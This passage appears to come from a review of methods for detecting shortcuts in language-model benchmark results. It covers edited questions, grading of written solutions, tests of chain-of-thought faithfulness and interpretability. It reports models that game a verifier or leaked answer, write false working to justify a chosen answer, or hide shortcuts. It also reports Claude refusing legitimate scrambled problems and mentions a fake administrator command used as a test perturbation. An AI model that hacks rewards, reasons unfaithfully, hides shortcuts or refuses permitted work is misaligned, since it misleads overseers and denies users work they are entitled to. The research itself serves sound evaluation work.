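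Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for this, called a mixed model. It describes the chance p that a model answers a question correctly as

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × v + u,

where v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate value for each of the 100 templates that captures how hard it is. The effect of the edits is b, which is negative if they lower accuracy. To see how uncertain b was, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation again. They did this 2,000 times for each model, always keeping the versions of a template together.

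Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop. If the edits had no effect on any model, about one in 20 would still reach significance by chance, so eight is good evidence that some of the drops were real. The other 12 models may also have been affected, since 100 originals are too few to detect a small drop.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To measure the effect, the re-evaluation added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. For the two shrimp problems above, this gives

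log 6 + log 30 + log 10 + log 90 ≈ 5.2 and log 15 + log 45 + log 17 + log 180 ≈ 6.3.

When they added this measure to the equation, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. Larger numbers therefore seem to explain part of the original result. They may not explain all of it even in those four models, because the new versions tend to have larger numbers, which makes either effect harder to estimate. The measure also ignores fractions and the operations the solver has to perform.

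The eight models did not all fail in the same way. Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt to get either a solution under set headings or a short Python program, which a computer then ran. For Microsoft's phi-2, the drop remained when the model wrote its solution in prose but disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests weak arithmetic. For Google's gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the solution had to begin with a list of the known quantities, perhaps because the model otherwise lost track of them.

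Only gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B appeared to rely purely on patterns learned in training. Their accuracy dropped only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues accept that a general sensitivity to prompt format could produce the same result.

All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the original study, so the re-evaluation shows little about current frontier models. It also left out the questions with an irrelevant sentence, which had produced the largest drops.

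### Irrelevant sentences

Apple had not released those questions, so for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new irrelevant sentence for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the sentences were usable. On the full set, the results resembled the original ones, in which GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0%.

GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 added sentences to be truly irrelevant. On those, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by no more than two points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the models had mostly guessed, reasonably, that the extra information was there for a purpose. For example, if a question gives a price and a later sentence corrects how many items were sold, a solver should probably use the correction.

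However, the filter may have been too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected as ambiguous a remark that the goods had cost €12 each last month, but accepted a remark that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February when the question was about a later month. Most people would ignore both. A second model, Claude Opus, approved 36% of the sentences, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. This makes the conclusion more convincing, although a sample of 117 may still be too small to detect a drop of a few points.

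A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret when the change adds contradictory instructions. Golsefid added such instructions, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator, to the same 100 GSM8K problems. All four models tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini, fell below 80% of their normal accuracy at some point in that range. But if a prompt contains a problem and an order to solve it differently, the original answer may no longer be the only reasonable one, so the test partly measures which instruction a model obeys.

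### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original questions | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Average over all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.6% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 68.4% | 70.0% |
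| Llama3.3-70B | 58.4% | 55.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 52.7% | 52.6% |

These drops are small, and the commercial models did not clearly do better than the open ones. Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 6.4 points but hardly affected Claude or GPT-5. Paraphrasing slightly raised the scores of both open models in the table. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

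The two commercial models had to reply with only a letter, which is not how people normally use them for hard questions. When Claude could reason in writing first, its average accuracy drop on three of the most harmful word-level edits shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. One of those edits deletes stopwords, very common words such as "the". Some standard lists of stopwords include "not", and deleting that word can change which answer is right.

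Typos in numbers can also make the drop in accuracy misleading, because changing a digit can change the problem. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that damage to numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. A test of whether a model can cope with typos should therefore leave the numbers unchanged.

The average drop in accuracy can be small even when many answers change. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of two questions, and gets all four right for the first question but only two right for the second. Its average score is 75%, and the variance of its marks is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Romanou and colleagues split this variance into two parts. The difference between the questions' average scores, 1 and 0.5, contributes 0.0625. The differences between versions of the same question contribute 0.125, the average of the variances for the two questions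 (0 and 0.25). Two thirds of the variance therefore comes from the edits.

In *Brittlebench*, this share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This does not mean that half of the open models' correct answers came from shortcuts, because a model that guesses on a hard question may change its guess after any edit, which raises the share even if its average score stays the same.

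A single kind of edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes must involve nearly tied models, but the result is a reason not to choose a model because of a small lead.

### Refusals and unreadable text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, edited AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 much more drastically. They left the mathematics unchanged but applied 13 rules to the text, such as adding double negatives, reversing each word, mixing in the letters of a second problem, or writing the text in a grid. The prompt explained how to decode all but the double negatives, and the researchers used a Python script to confirm that the original text could be recovered.

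| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score dropped sharply, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems it attempts, edited or not, but refuses half of the edited ones. Its score on the edited problems would be 45%, even though its ability to solve them had not changed.

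An examiner should therefore also report the accuracy on just the problems the model attempted. Those may be easier than the ones it refused, so the examiner should compare this figure with the model's accuracy on the original versions of the same problems.

Nemotron and Qwen scored poorly partly because they could not decode the text. In one format, the text runs left to right along the first row of a grid, right to left along the second, and so on. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen 16% in this format. When the text ran down and up the columns instead, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen about 1%. Both formats used the same problems, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

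To check for this, an examiner can first have the model write out the decoded problem. If the model gets the text wrong, its final answer is weak evidence of how it would have solved the problem.

Limits on output length can also cause failures. Golikov and colleagues stopped each output at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron produced 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit.

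All the models performed relatively well when the edits only replaced words or added double negatives. The open models' collapse in accuracy is good evidence that they cannot reliably unscramble text and solve a problem in the same response, but much weaker evidence that they used shortcuts on the original problems.

### Random edits and selected ones

The size of the drop also depends on which edits the test includes. Mondorf and colleagues searched for versions of a problem that a particular model would get wrong. They measured how much its solution to each version differed from its solutions to versions it had solved correctly, then changed one name or number at a time to increase that difference. Accuracy dropped up to five times as much on the resulting versions as on random ones.

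A random sample of a problem's versions can miss rare but serious failures. But a search for failures will also favour versions with harder arithmetic, and its result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives an extreme example, in which an expert's edits lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one problem from 70% to 20%.

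Singh and colleagues had language models rewrite GSM8K questions with new stories meant to leave the calculation and answer unchanged. They also rewrote questions from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-Plus, an older collection that includes changed numbers, distractors and harder operations. The averages below cover 14 model settings, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Edits to GSM8K | Average drop in points |
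|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 |

Part of the drop for new stories comes from a filter. When three older models agreed on a question, Singh and colleagues kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. In the strictest setting, they removed every question the three models agreed on, and the average relative drop in accuracy reached about 28%. As with the filtered medical questions, this selection would lower scores even if the new stories themselves did not. A fairer comparison would put the original questions through the same filter.

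Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including new ones such as Gemini 4 Carbon, on 136 families of four easy questions about things like counting objects, reading charts and following simple rules. They kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of individual attempts. On average, these five got all 16 attempts at a family right, four per question, for 85.8% of families.

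If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 0.97^16, or 61%, of the time. The failures must therefore cluster in particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the first questions in the families right, although at least three of each question's four raters had solved it.

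These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 handle small changes to easy questions well, but not perfectly. They don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary questions, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the test. They also don't measure how much accuracy drops when a model can't rely on a remembered answer, since all the questions were new.

### From a drop to a brittle share

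If an examiner has ruled out chance and other causes, a drop can give a rough estimate of how many answers depended on a shortcut. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 0.90 to 0.78. Let s be the share of questions that the model answered with a shortcut that always worked on the originals. After the edits, the shortcut fails and the model guesses, so it is still right a quarter of the time. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls by s × (1 − 0.25), which gives

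s = 0.12/0.75 = 0.16.

The model would have used the shortcut on 16% of all the questions, or about 18% of those it got right. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing one in each row.

| Assumption | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.16 |
| The shortcut worked on only 85% of the originals where the model used it | 0.20 |
| The edits broke the shortcut in only half of the cases | 0.32 |
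| Harder arithmetic caused 4 of the 12 points | 0.11 |
| The broken shortcut always leads to a wrong answer | 0.12 |
| When the shortcut fails, the model works the problem out and is right 80% of the time | 0.60 |

The last row matters most for models that have memorised a benchmark but could also solve it. Such a model may use remembered answers for 60% of the questions but lose only 12 points when memory no longer helps. The drop measures how much the score depended on memory, which can be much less than how often the model used it.

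Any error in the measured drop carries over to the estimate too. If the 12 points could be off by 5 in either direction, the first estimate ranges from 0.09 to 0.23. The calculation also misses any shortcut that the edits leave intact. Program C still gets full marks when only the factors change, so its brittle share would be estimated at zero.

### Edits that a model can learn

Passing a test of this kind shows only that a model can handle the edits in the test. A program could store 100 formulas, one for each GSM-Symbolic template. For the shrimp problem, it would divide the total by the peeling rate to get the peeling time, divide the total by the batch size and multiply by the cooking time per batch to get the total cooking time, and add the two. The program would answer all 5,000 questions correctly, along with any new ones made by changing the names and numbers in the same templates,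 but it could not solve a problem that needed a different formula.

A developer can move a language model in that direction by training it on published edits. When Mondorf and colleagues trained models on versions of the template problems, the models became more robust to such changes, and harder versions gave more consistent gains. A developer could also use Golikov and colleagues' rules for scrambling text to generate as much training material as they wanted. A model trained on that material might score well because it had practised reading text in a grid.

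Some researchers keep test questions private or make new ones so that individual questions are harder to memorise. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. Singh and colleagues designed their method to write new stories on every run. But a model can still learn the kind of edit from the published examples.

Training on many versions of a problem isn't necessarily cheating, because it may teach a model to ignore names and stories in general, which is what a developer should want. An examiner can test this by holding back a whole type of edit. If training on new names and numbers also reduces the drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant sentences, the model has probably learned more than how to handle the published edits.

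## Judging the method from the written solution

Language models usually write out a solution along with the answer, and an examiner can grade the solution's method separately. This can reveal a shortcut without editing the question, even if the examiner hadn't anticipated that shortcut. However, it only works if the written solution reflects how the model actually reached the answer.

### Finding the step that matters

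The examiner lists the methods an expert would accept, identifies the step the question is meant to test, and checks whether the solution includes it. For 37 × 48, long multiplication is acceptable, and so is 37 × 50 − 37 × 2 = 1,850 − 74 = 1,776. But suppose a solver writes that the answer must end in 6, because 7 × 8 = 56, and then picks 1,776 because it looks about right. The last digit rules out 1,779 but not 1,736 or 1,876, so checking it can't replace the multiplication, which the solver skipped.

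Ren and colleagues call such a correct solution a "hack". They ask three questions about a suspected shortcut. Does it replace a step that the question is testing, or only an incidental one? Does it bypass the ability being tested, or is it another legitimate way of using that ability? And does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

Guessing a candidate and checking it can be acceptable in one solution and not in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that this is 81% thallium. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. In a similar problem, a model derived an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the salt, tried iron, and used the equation to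 exclude the other candidates. Ren and colleagues class the first solution as a hack and the second as clean.

Checking the steps for mistakes is a poor substitute for this kind of grading. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 correct solutions, it flagged 53% of the clean ones for small slips and passed about 15% of the hacks. A numerical search can contain no errors and still skip the derivation.

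They sort hacks into five types and a remainder. For example, the search for six consecutive primes is classed as a numerical search. The last three columns give each type's share of the hacks in each subject.

| Type of hack | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates until one fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
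| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Asserts a formula instead of deriving it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

In a typical physics case, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. When it got stuck, it wrote that it had seen the problem before, correctly said the shape was a parabola, and added two lines of justification.

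These shares are rough. An early version of the automatic judge and the human experts agreed on the type for only 48% of the solutions that both flagged.

### How often models hack

To calibrate the automatic judge, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each solution went to one expert, who didn't know the judge's label. The experts classed 35.2% of the solutions as hacks.

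The final judge is a panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. They see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and the majority decides. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must both agree to flag it as a hack.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems (mostly from textbooks), 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. They also exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because the rate for easy problems comes only from strong models, while the other two come from all eleven models, including weak ones. With only the strongest current version from each developer, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

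The next table covers the competition and HLE problems together. The third column shows how many of a model's correct answers the panel classed as hacks, and the last shows the accuracy that remains after removing them.

| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
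| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini when flagged answers are removed. The lowest and highest figures in the third column, 8.2% and 44.1%, should be interpreted cautiously. GPT-4.1 solved only about 30 problems, so its 44.1% is roughly 15 answers. The rule for panel members favors Gemini, because both of its two judges had to flag a solution, while GPT-5.5 needed flags from only two of three.

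Newer versions don't always hack less. In a separate comparison, the hacking rate fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

### Whether the true rates are higher

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel misses hacks more often than it wrongly flags clean solutions. Among the solutions the experts labelled, it caught 63 of 103 hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%).

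But whether a judge over-counts or under-counts also depends on how common hacks are. If a share p of solutions are hacks, a judge with these error rates will flag

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p).

The flagged rate equals the true rate, p, when p is about 0.30. Above that, missed hacks outnumber false alarms and the judge under-counts. Below that, it over-counts, and it would flag 17% of solutions even if none were hacks. Solving for p gives the true rate implied by each flagged rate.

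| Problems | Flagged | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, all models | 37.4% | 46% |
| Competition, all models | 28.3% | 26% |
| HLE, strongest models | 26.3% | 21% |
| Competition, strongest models | 16.1% | Below zero |
| Easy | 2.2% | Below zero |

A rate below zero is impossible, so the judge's error rates can't be the same for every set of problems. With a 17% false-alarm rate, the panel would have wrongly flagged about 100 of the 603 easy solutions. It flagged about 13 in total, so its false-alarm rate on easy problems can't be much above 2%. This shows that the panel doesn't flag solutions indiscriminately, but it doesn't show how often the panel is wrong about a strong model's answer to a competition problem.

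The 17% is probably too high for ordinary hard problems as well. Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, and a clean solution that one judge wrongly flagged is more likely to be wrongly flagged by the next. For the same reason, the sample probably contains too many hacks that are easy for a judge to spot, so the 61% may also be too high. If the real figures were 8% and 50%, the panel would under-count hacks whenever they made up more than about 14% of solutions.

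A calculation that corrects for how the sample was chosen gives better support for the lower-bound claim. It raises the estimates for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. However, it applies to the earlier single judge, not to the panel. The claim is therefore plausible for the hardest problems, but there is little evidence for it where the flagged rate is low, as with Gemini's 8.2%.

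A judge also misses hacks when it can't do the work itself. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1,867. The early judge accepted the claim, while the human expert did the arithmetic. The panel caught 76% of the hacks in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where it would often have had to calculate the properties of rival compounds.

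The method also needs questions that test a derivation. Before calibration, the judge flagged 75.5% of solutions to a set of knowledge questions, which the model should answer by recall.

### Forbidding shortcuts

If a model hacks a problem that it could have solved properly, telling it not to use shortcuts should produce a proper solution. Ren and colleagues tested four such instructions on the three panel models, and each let the model say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The one with the smallest effect on accuracy explained how they would grade the solution and still allowed exhaustive searches where no analytic method exists. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

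| Instruction | Correct | Correct and not flagged | All solutions flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Mildest | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

They conclude that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts and that the models had little ability to solve the affected problems without them. The mildest instruction supports this, since accuracy fell by 1.7 points while the share of clean correct answers hardly changed. The strictest one also removed some clean solutions, which accounted for 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost. On competition mathematics, one instruction raised the share of clean correct answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could apparently solve some of the problems they had been hacking.

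A model may also respond to such an instruction by guessing the answer as before and writing a more convincing derivation for it. The option to decline reduces the incentive to do this, but a judge given only the text can't rule it out.

### The rules behind correct grids

On the ConceptARC grid puzzles, o3 was slightly more accurate than people when it received the grids as numbers. But about 27% of its correct grids came with unintended or wrong rules, compared with 7% for people. Beger and colleagues call a rule unintended if it fits all the examples but misses the idea the designers intended, and wrong if it doesn't fit the examples. Unintended rules account for 20.9 percentage points of o3's 27%, and wrong rules for 6.3. When four people classified 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed on about 85%.

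Many unintended rules relied on the numbers that encode the colours. In one puzzle, the solver has to recolour cells that are out of place. o3 picked the cells whose colour had the higher number, which happened to work in both examples. The numbers are arbitrary, so replacing them with symbols such as "?" and "&" shouldn't matter to a solver that uses shapes and positions. When Beger and colleagues tried this on ARC-AGI-1, a related set of puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format.

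The comparison with people is limited because they saw coloured pictures and so had no numbers to exploit. Nobody has tested which rules people would find in grids of digits. When o3 also received pictures, 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or wrong rules. That comparison is closer, but it covers only 140 grids, and o3 could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers.

The 7% for people is also uncertain because 19% of the rules behind their correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the figure to 8.9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. The human study didn't record rules for incorrect grids, so we can't tell how often people found the right rule but drew the wrong grid.

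When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 14.4% and 6.9%, and o3 showed the same pattern. Visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid, affected 49% to 77% of the puzzles, depending on the model. An examiner who looked only at grid accuracy would have concluded that Gemini could find hardly any of the rules.

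A model's rule can also change from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. Even if an examiner classifies one rule correctly, that rule may not be typical of how the model solves the puzzle.

Stating a rule correctly also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five uses of each rule. The models had to write the rule as a program, recognise valid examples, create a new one, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%.

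Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. A control for this used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Repeating one kind of test five times exposed a failure in 20.2% of trials, while running five different tests exposed one in 25.5%. Using the rule in different ways therefore reveals extra failures, but repetition alone would account for most of the total.

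### Unintended methods that work

An unintended method can still be a good one. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. For 37 × 48, the factors leave remainders of 1 and 3, so the product must leave 3. Of the four options, only 1,776 does. A solver can therefore prove which option is right without multiplying 37 by 48. Ren and colleagues would probably accept this method, since they allow solvers to eliminate explicit answer choices, but a teacher testing long multiplication might not.

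Whether the examiner should object depends on what the answer is supposed to show. The remainder method proves that the right option is 1,776. It also lets the solver handle similar multiple-choice tests, as long as no wrong option has the same remainder as the right one. But the solution is no evidence that the solver can multiply.

Beger and colleagues take a similar position. They don't count unintended rules as mistakes, and they note that unfamiliar methods can be welcome when the goal is to find new patterns in scientific data. They object to treating high scores as evidence of humanlike abstraction, which is what the puzzles were designed to measure.

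The following rates, calculated from their accuracy and rule figures for the models that received grids as numbers, show how well the two kinds of rule carried over to a new grid.

| Model | Correct grids with an intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Both kinds of rule fit all the examples, but the unintended ones led to the right grid much less often. This is evidence that they were more brittle over the range of grids the designers had in mind. It isn't conclusive, because models may use unintended rules more often on harder puzzles. The answer key also favours the intended rules. A few examples seldom determine a single rule, so a grid marked wrong may be a reasonable answer under another rule that fits them.

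### Written reasoning and the real process

All of this grading relies on what the model wrote. A sound derivation proves its answer however the model found it. But an examiner who sees long multiplication written out will also expect the model to multiply other numbers correctly, and that may be a mistake if the model looked up the answer and added the working afterwards.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

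The usual test is to plant a hint in the question. *CRoS* (2026) takes open-ended questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change. A second model then checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges it.

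The rates vary widely. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. It cites another in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, only 7%. It also cites a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a model that leaves out the hint may still have used the steps it wrote down.

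Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint, though much less often in the better models. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and gave plausible arguments each time, apparently because of a bias towards "yes" that did not appear in their written reasoning. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13% for one model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

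A written solution sometimes reveals that the model didn't reach its answer by the steps shown. A model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next step without comment. The final answer is right, but it can't have come from the steps as written. In other cases, the text gives no sign of the mismatch. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits to add 36 and 59, although it had partly used something like a lookup table.

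Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't get the answer without it. Most models can give the square root of 144 without first writing that 12 × 12 = 144, so removing that line doesn't change the answer. On a hard problem, the model may need to write down its intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, and other research that found models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise ties the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty.

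But even when a model needs the text, the content may not matter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes experiments in which strings of dots helped models solve problems they had previously failed, presumably because the extra tokens let them do more computation.

### Cutting the reasoning short

An examiner can test whether a model needed its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off early and making the model answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) do this at several points, sampling five answers to a mathematics problem at each. They plot the share of answers that earn the reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the score of their method, TRACE.

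Suppose a model earns the reward 0%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the straight lines joining these points is about 0.33. A model that already has the answer might earn the reward 80% of the time at the start and 100% at every later point, for an area of about 0.98. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area is above the average for the same model before training.

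One experiment produced known cases of cheating by training small models on mathematics problems in which the problem's ID number was the right answer. One problem asks in how many ways a student can shelve two Chinese, two English and three mathematics books if each language pair stays together and no two mathematics books are adjacent. The answer is 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48. The trained model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but that product is 96. The model had apparently written a false result to match the ID number.

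Wang and colleagues confirmed which answers depended on the leak by replacing it with a wrong number. They then compared TRACE with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of cheating responses caught with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 1. In one mathematics test, TRACE came close to 1 and Qwen2.5-72B levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-32B read the reasoning instead and scored below 0.1, while TRACE scored about 0.6.

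In another setup, the verifier accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The reasoning looked normal to a reader, but when Wang and colleagues cut it short, the models already gave negative answers.

TRACE needs a verifier to mark the early answers. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* replaces this with the model's confidence. After each step, it forces the model to start an answer and looks at the probabilities of the first token. If these are p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

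−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, which suggests that the model's choice is nearly fixed. Low entropy early in the reasoning is a sign of a shortcut.

On mathematics problems with a leaked answer, the entropy method and TRACE both reached an F1 of about 0.90 for Qwen2.5-3B, while GPT-4o reading the reasoning reached 0.62. On code, the entropy method scored 0.75, TRACE 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.38. The entropy method was also about ten times faster on the mathematics problems. Asking the model for its confidence often worked worse than chance, because models tended to report less confidence when using a shortcut.

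The first token can be misleading, though. All four options for 37 × 48 begin with 1. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, it could predict the first digit with certainty and the rest no better than chance.

In both papers, the shortcuts were planted deliberately and most of the models were small, so the scores may not carry over to large models with shortcuts that nobody planted. The second paper's thresholds were also chosen using responses already labelled as shortcuts or not, and someone examining a real model usually won't have those labels.

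An early answer shows that the model didn't need the rest of its reasoning, but not why. It may have found a leak, remembered the answer, or solved an easy problem before writing anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning on easy problems can raise the score and that the method works poorly on multiple-choice questions. They suggest also measuring the model on clean questions to see how early it normally settles on an answer. Training a model to avoid high scores might only teach it to hide the shortcut until the end.

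These tests would also miss many of the hacks that Ren and colleagues describe. A model that searches for six consecutive primes doesn't have the answer until the search is nearly over, so its curve would rise as late as an honest solver's. A reader can spot that search easily because the model has to write it down. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they disguised a leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model then had to do the calculation in its written reasoning, where Qwen2.5-72B could catch it.

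## Looking inside the model

Suppose program A's code always adds two rows of partial products. Anyone who reads the code can predict, without running it, that the program will fail on 37 × 148, which needs three rows. Similarly, examiners who look inside a language model and learn how it gets its answers could work out which new questions it will get wrong. They may also find shortcuts that don't appear in a written solution. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* lists these hidden shortcuts as detectable only from inside the model, although edited questions should expose some of them too.

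A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, arranged in layers, rather than readable code. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. Each neuron has a value, called its activation, that depends on the prompt. Researchers look for a circuit, the small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a particular task.

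### Finding a component and changing it

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares the main method to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies a variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run now produces the second run's result, that variable controls the result.

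In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a swap of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed its Texas features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept) and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", as it should if the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital. The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

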